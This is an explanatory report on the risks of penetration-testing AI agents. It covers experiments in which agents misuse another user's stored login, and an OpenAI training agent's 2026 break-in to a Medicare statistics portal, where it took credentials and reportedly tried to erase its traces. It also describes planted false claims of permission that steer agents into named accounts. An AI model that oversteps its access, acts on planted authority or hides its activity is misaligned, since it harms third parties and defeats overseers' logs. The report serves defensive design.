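To find out when agents would misuse a credential, the researchers built a stress test of 35 tasks. They gave each agent a list of the current user's logins but replaced one with a working login that belonged to someone else. The only sign of this was a username that didn't match. Each of the seven agents used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs and changed something in the other person's account in 4 to 15. DeepSeek used the wrong login in 31 runs and changed the account in 10 of those, so harm occurred in about 29% of its 35 runs.

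The researchers then changed only the wording around the login. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which each agent acted in the wrong account.

| Model | Record with no owner | Owner's name after the login | Same, with a warning that some sessions were for other users | Sentence about an earlier session, no owner | Same sentence, naming the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
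| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 23 | 18 | 0 |

The last two columns differ only in whether the sentence names the login's owner. Across these runs and those from an earlier set of 30 tasks, which two of the models also ran, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. Four models account for nearly all of that reduction, since the other three seldom misused the login even when its owner was unnamed. The effect also appeared in 35 tasks where the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't just matching names to email addresses. In those tasks, DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused the login 17 times when its owner was unnamed and never when the owner was named.

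A general instruction was much less effective. When the researchers told the agents to use a stored credential only if it belonged to the person they were serving, misuse of the unlabelled record fell from 31 to 13 runs for DeepSeek, from 28 to 18 for GPT-5.4 and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.

AppWorld's official check, the usual measure of success, also missed some of the harm. In 29 runs, an agent passed the check while using someone else's account. In one of them, DeepSeek passed all nine tests for the task even though it bought earbuds with another user's saved card and had them sent to that user's address. The owner's name was next to the login. A security firm that judged its agent only by whether it got into Company B's systems could miss the same kind of error.

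### What the results mean for a security agent

The researchers designed the stress test to create dangerous conditions, so its rates don't show how often misuse happens in practice. Misuse was high when memory lacked the user's own login and contained a single substitute. When they included the right login in memory beside the wrong one, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Sonnet.

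Those dangerous conditions are normal in a penetration test. When the agent reaches the contractor's login page at Company B, it probably has no login of its own, and its memory may contain exactly one that fits. AppWorld's agents could always look up the correct password, but a security agent usually can't.

Naming the owner may also help a security agent less. A stranger's name is a warning to a shopping agent, which has no reason to use a stranger's account, but a penetration tester routinely uses other people's accounts. A note that the password belongs to the maintenance contractor might make the agent more likely to use it. A more useful label would name the engagement in which the agent found the password and the systems where that client had allowed its use. The researchers didn't test this, or any security agent.

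Incorrect labels can also lead to misuse. When the researchers wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek misused the login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. When the owner's name was at the start of a record instead of in a sentence, DeepSeek misused the login in 32 runs and Sonnet in 30. The operator should therefore take the label from its own record of the engagement, as it would for a namespace, rather than let the model guess. A language model asked to work out the owners of unlabelled notes identified 69% of them, but none when the usernames were phone numbers.

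A correct label doesn't protect against a false claim of permission. When the researchers added an unverified statement that the agent had authority to use the named account, DeepSeek acted in that account in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8. Neither model did so in any run without the statement. Someone at Company B could plant such a statement in a file for the agent to read.

Even a failed login can reveal a password, because the service receives it before rejecting the attempt. In 3 of 105 runs with named owners, an agent combined the current user's name with the other person's password, and the service rejected the login. If the agent did this at Company B, the contractor's password could end up in Company B's logs even if the agent never entered the wrong account.

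Naming owners also lowered task completion. When memory contained only the current user's own logins, three models each completed 3 to 5 fewer of the 35 tasks with sentences naming the owner than with no memory. Putting the owner's name at the start of an ordinary record made the agents more willing to use stored logins, but in the stress test DeepSeek still misused logins in 4 cases and Sonnet in 3.

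The experiments were also limited to one simulated environment, and most of the memories came from templates. The researchers chose their main comparison after collecting most of the data, so they call it exploratory, although they had fixed the 35 tasks and the wording beforehand. In a smaller check with a simulated shop that authenticates customers before acting, other customers' records appeared for 86 of 115 tasks but led to no extra access to those customers' accounts.

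The researchers recommend owner labels as a second layer behind access control. For the contractor's password, the separate store and the proxy should come first, and the label should help if both fail. These protections matter little once the hospital has changed the password, unless the contractor still uses the old one elsewhere. The operator should therefore ask the hospital to raise possible reuse with the contractor before closing the engagement.

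## The case for keeping records after an engagement ends

Suppose Hospital A changes the contractor's password, and the operator destroys the agent's machine, its notes and its copy of the password. Six weeks later, the hospital's staff find an account they don't recognise on the maintenance server. The operator can't tell them whether the agent created the account during the test or an intruder did, because it has destroyed the records it would need to check.

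Clients also need evidence for ordinary repairs. An engineer fixing a flaw usually starts by reproducing it, which may require the exact request the agent sent and the server's reply. If a hospital's medical system fails during a test, the hospital and the operator may disagree about the cause. The hospital could ask a human tester what happened, but an agent whose data has been deleted has no record of the test, and the model might invent a plausible account. Deleting the records promptly protects the client's secrets, but it also removes evidence of any mistakes the operator made.

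Some checks can only happen after a session ends, so they require records that outlast it. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes how OpenAI reviews its coding agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model, not running a security test, and the model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. It found a way to run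 commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by reviewing old records. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company first had evidence on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and the agency confirmed the weakness five days later.

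Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have found out about the breach by itself. Australia's prime minister said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

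OpenAI's first account also needed correcting. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), reproduced by IT-Online, said instead that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI could presumably make that correction only because it still had records to re-examine.

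The wider review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, though a notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent reached private information. Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) puts the archive at about 50 petabytes and the cost of searching it at over half a million dollars a day. AI systems narrow down the records in three rounds before researchers read any.

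### What a 30-day rule could have destroyed

Suppose OpenAI had deleted the records of every run after 30 days. OpenAI evidently kept these records for longer, so what follows is inference.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-day rule deletes the records | 18 July | 30 |
| OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 32 |
| OpenAI has documented the Medicare breach | 12 August | 55 |
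| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness | 15 September | 89 |
| OpenAI's statement mentions credentials | 28 September | 102 |

The rule would have deleted the records two days before OpenAI had reason to look for them. Traces might have survived in Services Australia's logs, but apparently nobody there was looking. The breach would probably have stayed unknown, and the server might still have the same weakness.

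A 90-day rule would have left enough time to find and report the breach, but the records would have been deleted before the statement that mentioned credentials. The operator therefore needs a way to suspend deletion as well as a sensible retention period. Even a 35-day rule would have been enough if OpenAI had stopped all deletion on 20 July.

The case for keeping everything is weaker. OpenAI's archive may well contain the credentials its agent took from Services Australia, and a security firm that kept complete records would be storing ways into all its clients' networks. To report the breach, OpenAI needed to know what the agent did, on which server and when, and enough for the agency to identify and change the credentials, but it didn't need the credentials themselves. But someone searching for unexpected behaviour can't know beforehand which details will matter, so a brief log could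 miss something important. That is a reason to also keep fuller evidence that few people can open.

### What guidance and law require

The duties depend on whose data the agent collected and who holds it. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), also known as NIST SP 800-115, is a standard reference for US security testers. Its recommendations are voluntary for private firms. It has separate sections on collecting, transmitting and destroying test data, according to an index by Fluid Attacks, a security company.

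In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when the agent's files include personal data, such as staff names and logins. The hospital would normally be the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the operator would be its processor. Under Article 28, their contract must let the hospital choose whether the operator deletes or returns the personal data when the service ends. The operator must also delete remaining copies unless EU or national law requires it to store them. The article sets no specific deadline for deletion. It also requires the operator to give the hospital the information needed to show compliance, which would be difficult if the operator had kept no records.

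Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. A nurse whose login appears in the evidence could ask the hospital to erase it once the hospital no longer needs it. The right doesn't cover data that the hospital must keep by law or needs for a legal claim.

If Hospital A takes card payments, it also has to follow the data security standard of the PCI Security Standards Council, the card industry's standards body. Version 4 requires organisations that handle card data to keep the results of penetration tests and repairs for at least 12 months. The hospital has this duty under contracts, not legislation. The duty covers the results, so it doesn't require anyone to keep every password the agent found. The council's separate guidance on penetration testing recommends that testers also keep their evidence for a period, subject to local law.

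The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers threat-led testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against a financial firm's live systems. Regulators select which financial firms must do this testing, so the requirement could apply to a bank but not to Hospital A. The firm's contract with outside testers must ensure that their handling of the results, including storage and destruction, creates no risk for the firm.

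Once the logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A penetration-testing agent is probably not high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

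Government work is subject to different rules. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR doesn't cover national security either. US federal agencies may destroy records only under schedules approved by the National Archives, so an agency couldn't simply promise to wipe everything after a tasking. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 regulates hacking under warrant, which it calls equipment interference. It requires the authorities to destroy every copy of the material they obtain once they have no relevant grounds for keeping it. The American and British laws predate today's agents, and it isn't obvious how they apply to a lesson or an embedding that an agent wrote from material they cover.

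Reporting duties may add to the pressure to keep records, because a company can't report an incident it has no way of discovering. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that Australia's government has accepted proposals to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, and plans legislation for 2027.

An operator can usually satisfy both a 12-month retention rule and a deletion request if it stores test results separately from personal data. The contract should specify what the operator keeps, for how long, and who can extend the period.

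### An action log without secret values

The action log is the record the operator should be able to read after the job. An entry might state that at 14:02, during Hospital A's engagement, the agent used credential 17 to log in to the maintenance server, and that the login succeeded. "Credential 17" is the reference that replaced the contractor's password before the model could read it. The log's entries for new accounts would also let the operator answer the hospital's question about the account nobody recognises.

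The agent shouldn't write this log itself. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức* describes a report by the security firm Asymmetric Security that OpenAI's agents tried to erase traces of their activity after entering government websites without permission. The proxy that carries the agent's requests can write the entries and send them to storage the agent can't reach. The proxy should also record blocked requests, which may be the first sign that the agent is trying to leave its scope. A separate monitor has to record commands that don't pass through the proxy, such as those that change files on the agent's own machine.

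To make later changes detectable, the operator can link the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse by calculation. If *e<sub>i</sub>* is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, the operator calculates

*h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*h<sub>i−1</sub>*, *e<sub>i</sub>*)

Each code depends on the entry and on the code before it, so changing one entry changes every code after it. The operator sends the latest code to the hospital each day. If someone at the operator later edited an entry, the recalculated codes would no longer match the hospital's. The method can't reveal an action that the software never recorded.

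Even without passwords, the log is sensitive. It contains server names and the steps of successful attacks, and a file name may include a patient's name. The operator should therefore keep it with the hospital's other data and delete it on an agreed date.

### Why a plain hash can reveal a secret

To record which secret the agent found, the operator needs a keyed fingerprint, because a plain hash gives little protection, especially when the secret is short.

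Suppose the agent finds a five-digit code for the hospital's medicine store. There are only 100,000 possible codes, so someone who steals the log can hash each one and look for a match. At a million hashes a second, which an ordinary computer can manage, this takes at most a tenth of a second.

Adding a random value, called a salt, before hashing doesn't solve the problem if the log contains the salt. The thief can't use a table of hashes calculated earlier, but can still try the 100,000 codes with that salt. A deliberately slow hash function helps only a little, because even at a tenth of a second per attempt, trying every code would take under three hours.

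A keyed fingerprint is usually made with a keyed hash called HMAC. The log contains HMAC(*K*, code), and the operator stores the secret key *K* elsewhere. A thief without *K* can't calculate the result for any guess, and a random 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try. If the key leaks, the thief again has only 100,000 guesses to try.

A staff member who can ask the operator's software to check guesses can also attack a keyed hash without seeing the key, by trying all the codes. The software should limit and record these requests. The operator should also use a new key for each engagement, because with a shared key, matching hashes in two clients' logs would reveal that the clients had a password in common.

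### Evidence that only the client can open

Screenshots, full server replies and copied files may be necessary to reproduce a finding, but the operator's staff rarely need them after the report. The operator can seal this material so that only the hospital can open it.

Before the test, the hospital creates a pair of keys and gives the operator the public one, which can encrypt but not decrypt. At the end, the operator encrypts the evidence with a new random key, encrypts that key with the hospital's public key, and destroys its copies of the random key and the original files. The operator can then store the encrypted evidence but can't read it. If the hospital needs the evidence, it uses its private key to recover the random key, then uses the random key to decrypt the evidence.

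When the package expires, the hospital has to destroy its private key and any backups of it, and the operator has to delete the package, because the expiry date alone doesn't stop anyone from opening it. The hospital should use a different pair of keys for each engagement, so that destroying one private key doesn't affect evidence from other engagements. Harvested passwords should normally stay out of the package, because the keyed fingerprint can serve as proof. If the hospital insists on having a password itself, it should change that password first.

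OpenAI is developing something similar for its own customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes a system that looks for signs of misuse across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read the content. Some customers keep the content on infrastructure they control, and OpenAI plans to offer storage on its own infrastructure under keys the customer controls. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share the content. Automated checks can still miss misuse that nobody anticipated, and OpenAI would need its customers' help to repeat a search like the one that uncovered the Medicare breach.

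Sealing also lets the client withhold evidence that others may need. If the agent had damaged the hospital's server, the hospital could refuse to open a package that showed its own staff were partly to blame. To prevent this, the two sides could leave a copy of the key with an independent third party, who would release it under conditions in the contract. That copy would also protect the hospital if it lost its own key, but the third party would have to destroy it on the expiry date too.

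The Medicare case is harder because Services Australia wasn't OpenAI's client. If the hospital's agent entered the contractor's network, the hospital might hold the only key to the evidence, and the contractor would not know there was any evidence to ask for. The readable action log therefore has to cover every system the agent contacted, including those outside the scope, so that the operator can warn the right organisation.

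### Who can read the records, and when they go

Encryption does little good if the same engineers run the agents, read the logs and control the deletion schedule. The operator should give these jobs to different people. The agents should have no access to the hospital's log. An investigator should be able to open it only for a stated reason and with a second person's approval, and the system should record each access.

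| Material | Who can read it | When to destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes and raw files | The agent, during the job | At the end, after sealing any evidence the hospital needs |
| Harvested passwords | The proxy | Once the hospital confirms that it has changed them |
| Action log | Named investigators and the hospital | On an agreed date, perhaps a year after the job |
| Sealed evidence | The hospital, or someone it authorises | Once the hospital has confirmed its repairs and no legal claim is likely |

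An investigator also needs to be able to suspend deletion, since an incident may be discovered just before the records are due to be deleted. For each suspension, the investigator should record the engagement, the reason and a review date. Without a review date, the operator could keep the hospital's records indefinitely, even after the investigation has finished.

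## Whether deletion reaches every copy

Even after Hospital A changes the contractor's password, the operator has reason to erase its copies, because the contractor may use the same password for other customers and the records around it describe the hospital's network. Suppose the filter between the agent's tools and the model missed the password because it was in the middle of a long document, the agent saved the password in a note, and the operator later deleted the note.

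### Six copies of one password

By the time the operator deleted the note, other copies of the password existed. On the evening it found the password, the agent included it in a summary of the day's work. A week later, the agent used the summary to write a lesson for other jobs about the maintenance software and gave the password as an example. The memory software computed an embedding of each text and added it to a search index. The database wrote everything to disk, and a nightly backup copied the disk. The model provider received the password in every prompt that contained the document or the note.

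| Copy | After the operator deletes the note | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Still readable | Deleting everything the agent wrote from the note |
| Lesson | Still readable on other clients' jobs | Tracing the lesson back through the summary |
| Embedding of the note | Missing from search results, but often still in the index file | Rebuilding the index, or destroying the key that encrypts it |
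| Free space in the database | The text stays until the database reuses the space | Overwriting the space, or destroying the key |
| Backup | Unchanged | Destroying the backup, or the key that encrypts it |
| Model provider's logs | Unchanged | Deletion by the provider |

The summary and the lesson survive because they are separate records. The embedding and the text in the database's free space survive because most software performs only a logical deletion, which stops normal searches from returning a record but may leave its contents on disk. Across 435 works on agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues found more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on discarding it.

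### Asking an agent to forget

The obvious way to delete something from an agent's memory is to tell the agent to forget it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with BEMULA, a benchmark of 50 invented conversations containing 135 such requests. Each request covers a single fact, a whole subject, a period of time, or a conclusion the agent could draw from other facts. The researchers tested six memory systems, each with up to three language models.

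To pass, a system had to stop revealing the fact, even when asked five kinds of trick question, while still remembering unrelated facts and being able to learn similar new ones. Each conversation had a second version without the requests, so a system got no credit for forgetting something it had never stored. The best system passed 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

The test is strict because one wrong answer fails the whole request. When scored only on direct questions about the forgotten facts, the memory systems succeeded 7% to 41% of the time, depending on the system and the model.

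Most deletion requests changed nothing in the store. The simplest system could not delete anything, so it saved the request as another record. SimpleMem turns each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. With one model, LangMem also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, such as the user's street address. When users replaced an old fact with a new one, the systems using the two stronger models usually gave the new one, but they often gave the old one when asked trick questions.

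An operator can delete an agent's records directly instead of asking the agent to forget them. But if an engineer tells the agent to forget a contractor's password and takes its reply as confirmation, the password may remain. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes such failures in commercial assistants. A user removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot agreed, then used the fact in a later answer because it was still in the chat history. ChatGPT repeated a fact in the next exchange after a user asked it to forget it. Gemini lets users delete individual messages, but its later replies still revealed what the deleted messages contained.

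These are single examples from consumer products, but Ohrimenko also measured the problem. She gave an agent ten facts about each of 100 invented people, asked it to forget one fact per person, and then asked about that fact. An agent that used GPT-5 nano and kept its whole history still answered 98.5% of these questions correctly. On a second set of facts, about fictional authors, accuracy on the "forgotten" facts rose from 89% to 95% after the requests. She suggests this happened because each request repeated the fact closer to the question. An engineer who quoted the contractor's password in a request to forget it would add another copy of it.

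### Deleting everything written from a record

Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, deletes by lineage, the record of which stored items the agent used to write each new one. Whenever the model replies, DeLLM notes which earlier messages were in the prompt. Let *R*(*m*) be the set of replies that had message *m* in their prompts. To forget *m*, DeLLM deletes the set

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ ⋃<sub>*r* ∈ *R*(*m*)</sub> Dep(*r*)

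This covers the message, every reply written with it in the prompt, every reply written with one of those replies in the prompt, and so on. For the contractor's password, it would cover the note, the summary and the lesson, even if the lesson had reworded everything.

Long prompts make this set very large, so DeLLM adds only the five most relevant earlier messages to each prompt. After the deletions, its agent answered 2.5% of the questions about forgotten facts on the invented people, compared with 1.7% for an agent with no memory. Its accuracy on the other facts didn't fall.

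The usual alternative is to search for records that resemble the unwanted one and delete those. Ohrimenko tested this method on 20 of the invented people. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required a search so broad that accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to about 26%. An operator that used this method to delete notes about the contractor would have to choose between leaving copies behind and losing unrelated findings.

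DeLLM keeps deleted messages out of future prompts, but it can do this by marking them as unavailable without removing them from the disk. Someone who steals the disk may still be able to read them.

### Embeddings, free space and backups

Many vector stores keep their embeddings in an HNSW index, a graph that links each embedding to similar ones. Searches follow these links, so removing an embedding could break a route to others. The software therefore often marks the embedding as deleted but leaves it in the graph.

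In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested three such stores: ChromaDB, FAISS and Weaviate. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into each and deleted 500. They then recovered all 500 embeddings from ChromaDB's files and from FAISS. The type of FAISS index they tested has no delete function. They couldn't read Weaviate's file format directly, but Weaviate's storage grew after the deletion, which suggests that the embeddings were still there.

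A model called Vec2Text can turn an embedding back into approximate text. It recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people. It recovered the patient's surname from about half of 1,000 synthetic patient records, but no medical record numbers or dates of birth. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until Chakraborttii and colleagues retrained it on medical text.

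Since record numbers weren't recovered, a random password probably wouldn't be either. But an attacker who can guess likely passwords could check them against the embedding. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 35 secrets in an agent's memory and deleted them. They then gave an attacker 100 possible sentences for each secret, identical except for the secret. By choosing the sentence whose embedding was closest to a recovered embedding, the attacker identified 26 of the 35 secrets. A password made of the hospital's name and a year would be a good target for this attack.

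Deleted text can also stay in the database. When SQLite, a common small database, deletes a row, it normally marks the space as free and leaves the old text there until it reuses the space. PostgreSQL, which PentAGI uses, also leaves deleted rows on disk until a later clean-up.

Ameur and colleagues found this problem in mem0, an open-source program that writes and stores memories for agents. They sent it six messages containing three secrets, and it wrote 11 memories. They then used mem0's own functions to search for memories about each secret and delete every match. That removed three memories, and none of the remaining ones mentioned a secret. Yet all three secrets were still in mem0's files. Its vector store still contained the old text, and a separate history database saves the text of deleted memories by design. In a run with 60 messages, mem0 deleted 20 memories, and six secrets were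 still in the history database afterwards.

Encryption can make most of this residue unreadable. Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted the embeddings with a separate key for each user and time period, and destroyed the key when the user asked for deletion. Deletion took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and Vec2Text then recovered none of the personal details. Rebuilding the index without the deleted embeddings took about 900 times as long and left earlier copies intact.

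Deleting a key makes a backup unreadable only if the operator encrypted the data before backing it up and the key is actually erased. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that if a program keeps its keys in SQLite, a deleted key can stay in the database's free space, just as a deleted password can. They recommend storing keys in separate hardware or overwriting them in memory before deletion.

### The model provider's copies

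The operator can't delete the provider's logs or destroy a key the provider holds. The operator's contract with the provider should therefore specify how long the provider keeps prompts and replies, and whether it keeps them longer when an automatic check flags them as possible misuse. Longer retention of flagged material matters because a penetration test consists largely of the commands such checks look for. If the operator uses a model through a restricted programme for security work, it should ask whether that programme has its own retention terms, since a general promise of short retention may not apply.

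The operator should also ask what the provider's delete function covers. Ohrimenko notes that OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that, to remove a piece of information, they may have to delete both the saved memory and the whole chat in which they shared or mentioned it. A security agent would normally use the provider's API instead of a chat product, so its operator needs the API's terms.

An operator can keep a password out of the model provider's logs by having a filter replace it with a reference before it enters a prompt. For secrets that the filter misses, the operator has to either rely on the provider to delete them or run the model on its own machines and manage the logs itself.

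### How LinEra makes derived memories unreadable

If each record were encrypted with its own key, destroying the deleted note's key would make the note, its old backups and its traces in free space unreadable. The summary would have a different key, so it would still be readable. Ameur and colleagues designed LinEra to solve this problem by making the key to each derived memory depend on the keys to everything it came from.

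In LinEra, a source is anything the agent received, such as a message or a tool's output, and each source has its own key. When the agent writes a summary, LinEra combines the keys of all the summary's parents with a value unique to the summary:

*k*<sub>summary</sub> = HKDF(*k*<sub>1</sub>, *k*<sub>2</sub>, …, *k<sub>m</sub>*, *u*)

HKDF is a standard function for producing keys from other secrets, and nobody can calculate its result if any input is missing. The key to the lesson depends on the key to the summary. Once the operator destroys the key to the document that contained the password, nobody can calculate the keys to the note, the summary or the lesson. The operator doesn't have to find those records, and their copies in old backups become unreadable too.

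LinEra also has to destroy one source's key without affecting the others. It calculates all the keys from one master secret using a puncturable function, because storing thousands of separate keys would be unwieldy. "Puncturing" the function at one point permanently stops it from producing that key, but it can still produce all the others.

The function generates keys in a tree. The master secret at the top produces two secrets, each of those produces two more, and so on down to the bottom row, where the secrets are the keys. Each step uses a hash function, so anyone who has a secret can calculate the secrets below it but not the ones above it.

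To destroy key 3 in a tree with eight keys, the operator first calculates three secrets: the one that produces keys 5 to 8, the one that produces keys 1 and 2, and key 4. The operator saves these, then destroys the master secret and every other secret on the path down to key 3. The saved secrets can still produce the other seven keys, but nothing that remains can produce key 3. LinEra's tree has 32 levels, so each deletion adds at most 32 small secrets to the saved set.

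LinEra treats embeddings as derived memories too. It stores them in encrypted blocks, and the key to each block depends on the keys to all the memories in it. Before a deletion, LinEra opens the affected blocks and then rebuilds them without the erased memories, so old copies of the blocks become unreadable.

### Which records count as parents

Whether deletion reaches every copy depends on recording the right parents for each memory. Ameur and colleagues recommend what they call the sound rule, under which a memory's parents are everything in the model's prompt when it wrote the memory, so the software doesn't have to work out which parts the model used. If the password was anywhere in the prompt, the new memory is recorded as depending on it.

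They compared this with a looser rule that records only the three items in the prompt whose embeddings are closest to the new memory. The looser rule keeps more memories after a deletion, but it can fail to record an item the memory came from. For example, a summary of a whole day at the hospital might contain the password in one line but not resemble the document the password came from.

LinEra has a mathematical proof of security when it uses the sound rule. The proof assumes an attacker who can read all the storage at all times, including backups and deleted files, and who steals the current keys after the deletion. If the encryption and the hash functions are secure, this attacker learns nothing about the contents of the erased source or of any memory derived from it. The attacker can still see the sizes of the records, when the agent wrote them, and which records were derived from which.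 For a security firm, that could reveal how large an engagement was and which engagements contributed to a lesson.

To test the methods, Ameur and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, write memories from 128 sessions of long conversations between two people. They planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, and the model copied 14 of them exactly into its memories. After the deletion requests, an attacker received every file and all the current keys.

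| Method | Exact secrets in readable memories | Exact secrets in the raw files | Secrets that left any trace | Records erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 14 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| One key per record | 14 | 0 | 22 | 35 |
| One key per epoch | 14 | 0 | 22 | 35 |
| LinEra, looser rule | 0 | 0 | 3 | 56 |
| LinEra, sound rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 526 |

A "trace" here can be as little as a memory that mentions a door code without giving the number. With one key per record, the attacker found traces of 22 secrets but the exact wording of only 14. Even a trace could matter to Hospital A, since an intruder who reads that its contractor has a stored password learns where to look.

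Per-epoch keys failed because the software saved everything except the secret under a new key before destroying the old one, and the saved data included whatever the model had written from the secret. An operator avoids this problem by destroying the only key to a whole engagement without first saving any of its data.

The leaks were worse with a larger model. In a test with ten full conversations, a model with 7 billion parameters copied 60 of 71 secrets exactly into its memories. Traces of 70 survived logical deletion, and traces of 67 survived with one key per record. LinEra's looser rule left traces of 13, and the sound rule left none. The tested models are far smaller than the ones security agents normally use, so the number of copied secrets could be very different in practice, but LinEra's guarantee doesn't depend on how often a model copies them.

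### What LinEra cannot erase

Ameur and colleagues identify three limits that would apply to any storage system. LinEra can't remove what the model's weights already contain, and it can't recall anything that left the system before the deletion, including the prompts in the provider's logs. It also can't remove information that another source contains. If the contractor's password was in two files on the hospital's server, erasing one file leaves the other and everything derived from it.

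The keys are another weak point. The proof assumes the attacker never saw the secrets LinEra held before the deletion. If a nightly backup includes the master secret, anyone with that backup can decrypt the erased records. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the secrets in a hardware security module, a device built to store keys. The operator would also have to exclude the secrets from ordinary backups.

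The overlap between sources is harder to deal with, because ordinary records can together reveal a fact that no single record contains. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 456 invented secrets in conversations lasting one to three months. In one example, a user asks an assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. One record shows the hiring, another names the firm's owner, and others connect the owner to the finance chief.

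On average, eight messages gave evidence of each secret, and about 16 different combinations of them revealed it. The system has forgotten a secret if it has deleted every message that states it and at least one message from every combination that reveals it. Deleting three well-chosen messages was usually enough to break every combination, but the system had to find them.

Zhang and colleagues tested five memory designs with four language models. They asked about each secret in two ways. In one, the agent searched its own memory as usual. In the other, they gave the same model all the surviving evidence.

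They first deleted the messages that stated the secret and everything derived from them, much as LinEra would. In the simplest design, which stores every message word for word, the share of correct answers the agent reached through its own search fell from over 90% to between 57% and 60%. But the deletion had mostly made the secrets harder to find, since the model could still work out between 85% and 99% of them across all five designs when given the surviving evidence.

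In a further clean-up, the system retrieved 20 related messages and a language model chose ten of them to delete. The model could still work out 39% to 76% of the secrets. Deleting all 20 helped only slightly more, mainly because the search had missed much of the evidence, which often mentioned the same people and firms as the deletion request but in different words. Choosing the ten deletions from 60 messages instead of 20 reduced the share of recoverable secrets by 12 to 24 percentage points, depending on the system and model.

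These figures come from deliberately planted evidence, so they don't show how often such evidence occurs in real records. Scattered records can reveal a hospital's choice of contractor or the layout of its network, but not a random password they never mention. The risk is greatest when an operator deletes selected findings and keeps the rest for a returning client. Erasing the whole engagement also removes the evidence within it, though Company B's records may still contain information about the contractor they share.

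### How much else disappears

Under the sound rule, erasing one source also erases every memory written with that source in the prompt, even if the model did not use it. The 35 deletions in the first LinEra experiment erased 526 records.

The amount lost depends on how many sources lie behind each memory. Suppose a memory depends on *f* sources, and users ask to forget a random share *p* of all sources. The memory survives only if nobody asks to forget any of its sources. Each source escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so the memory survives with probability of about

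(1 − *p*)<sup>*f*</sup>

If users forget 1% of sources, a memory with four sources has a 96% chance of surviving, because 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96. With 100 sources, the chance falls to 37%.

Ameur and colleagues' measurements fit this formula well. They compared two ways of writing memories with the 7-billion-parameter model. In one, the model summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries. In the other, it wrote facts from only four consecutive messages at a time. To measure the practical effect of the losses, they asked questions whose evidence had survived and scored each answer out of 100 for how closely its words matched the correct answer.

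| Measure | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sources behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost after forgetting 1% of sources | 73.0% | 3.8% |
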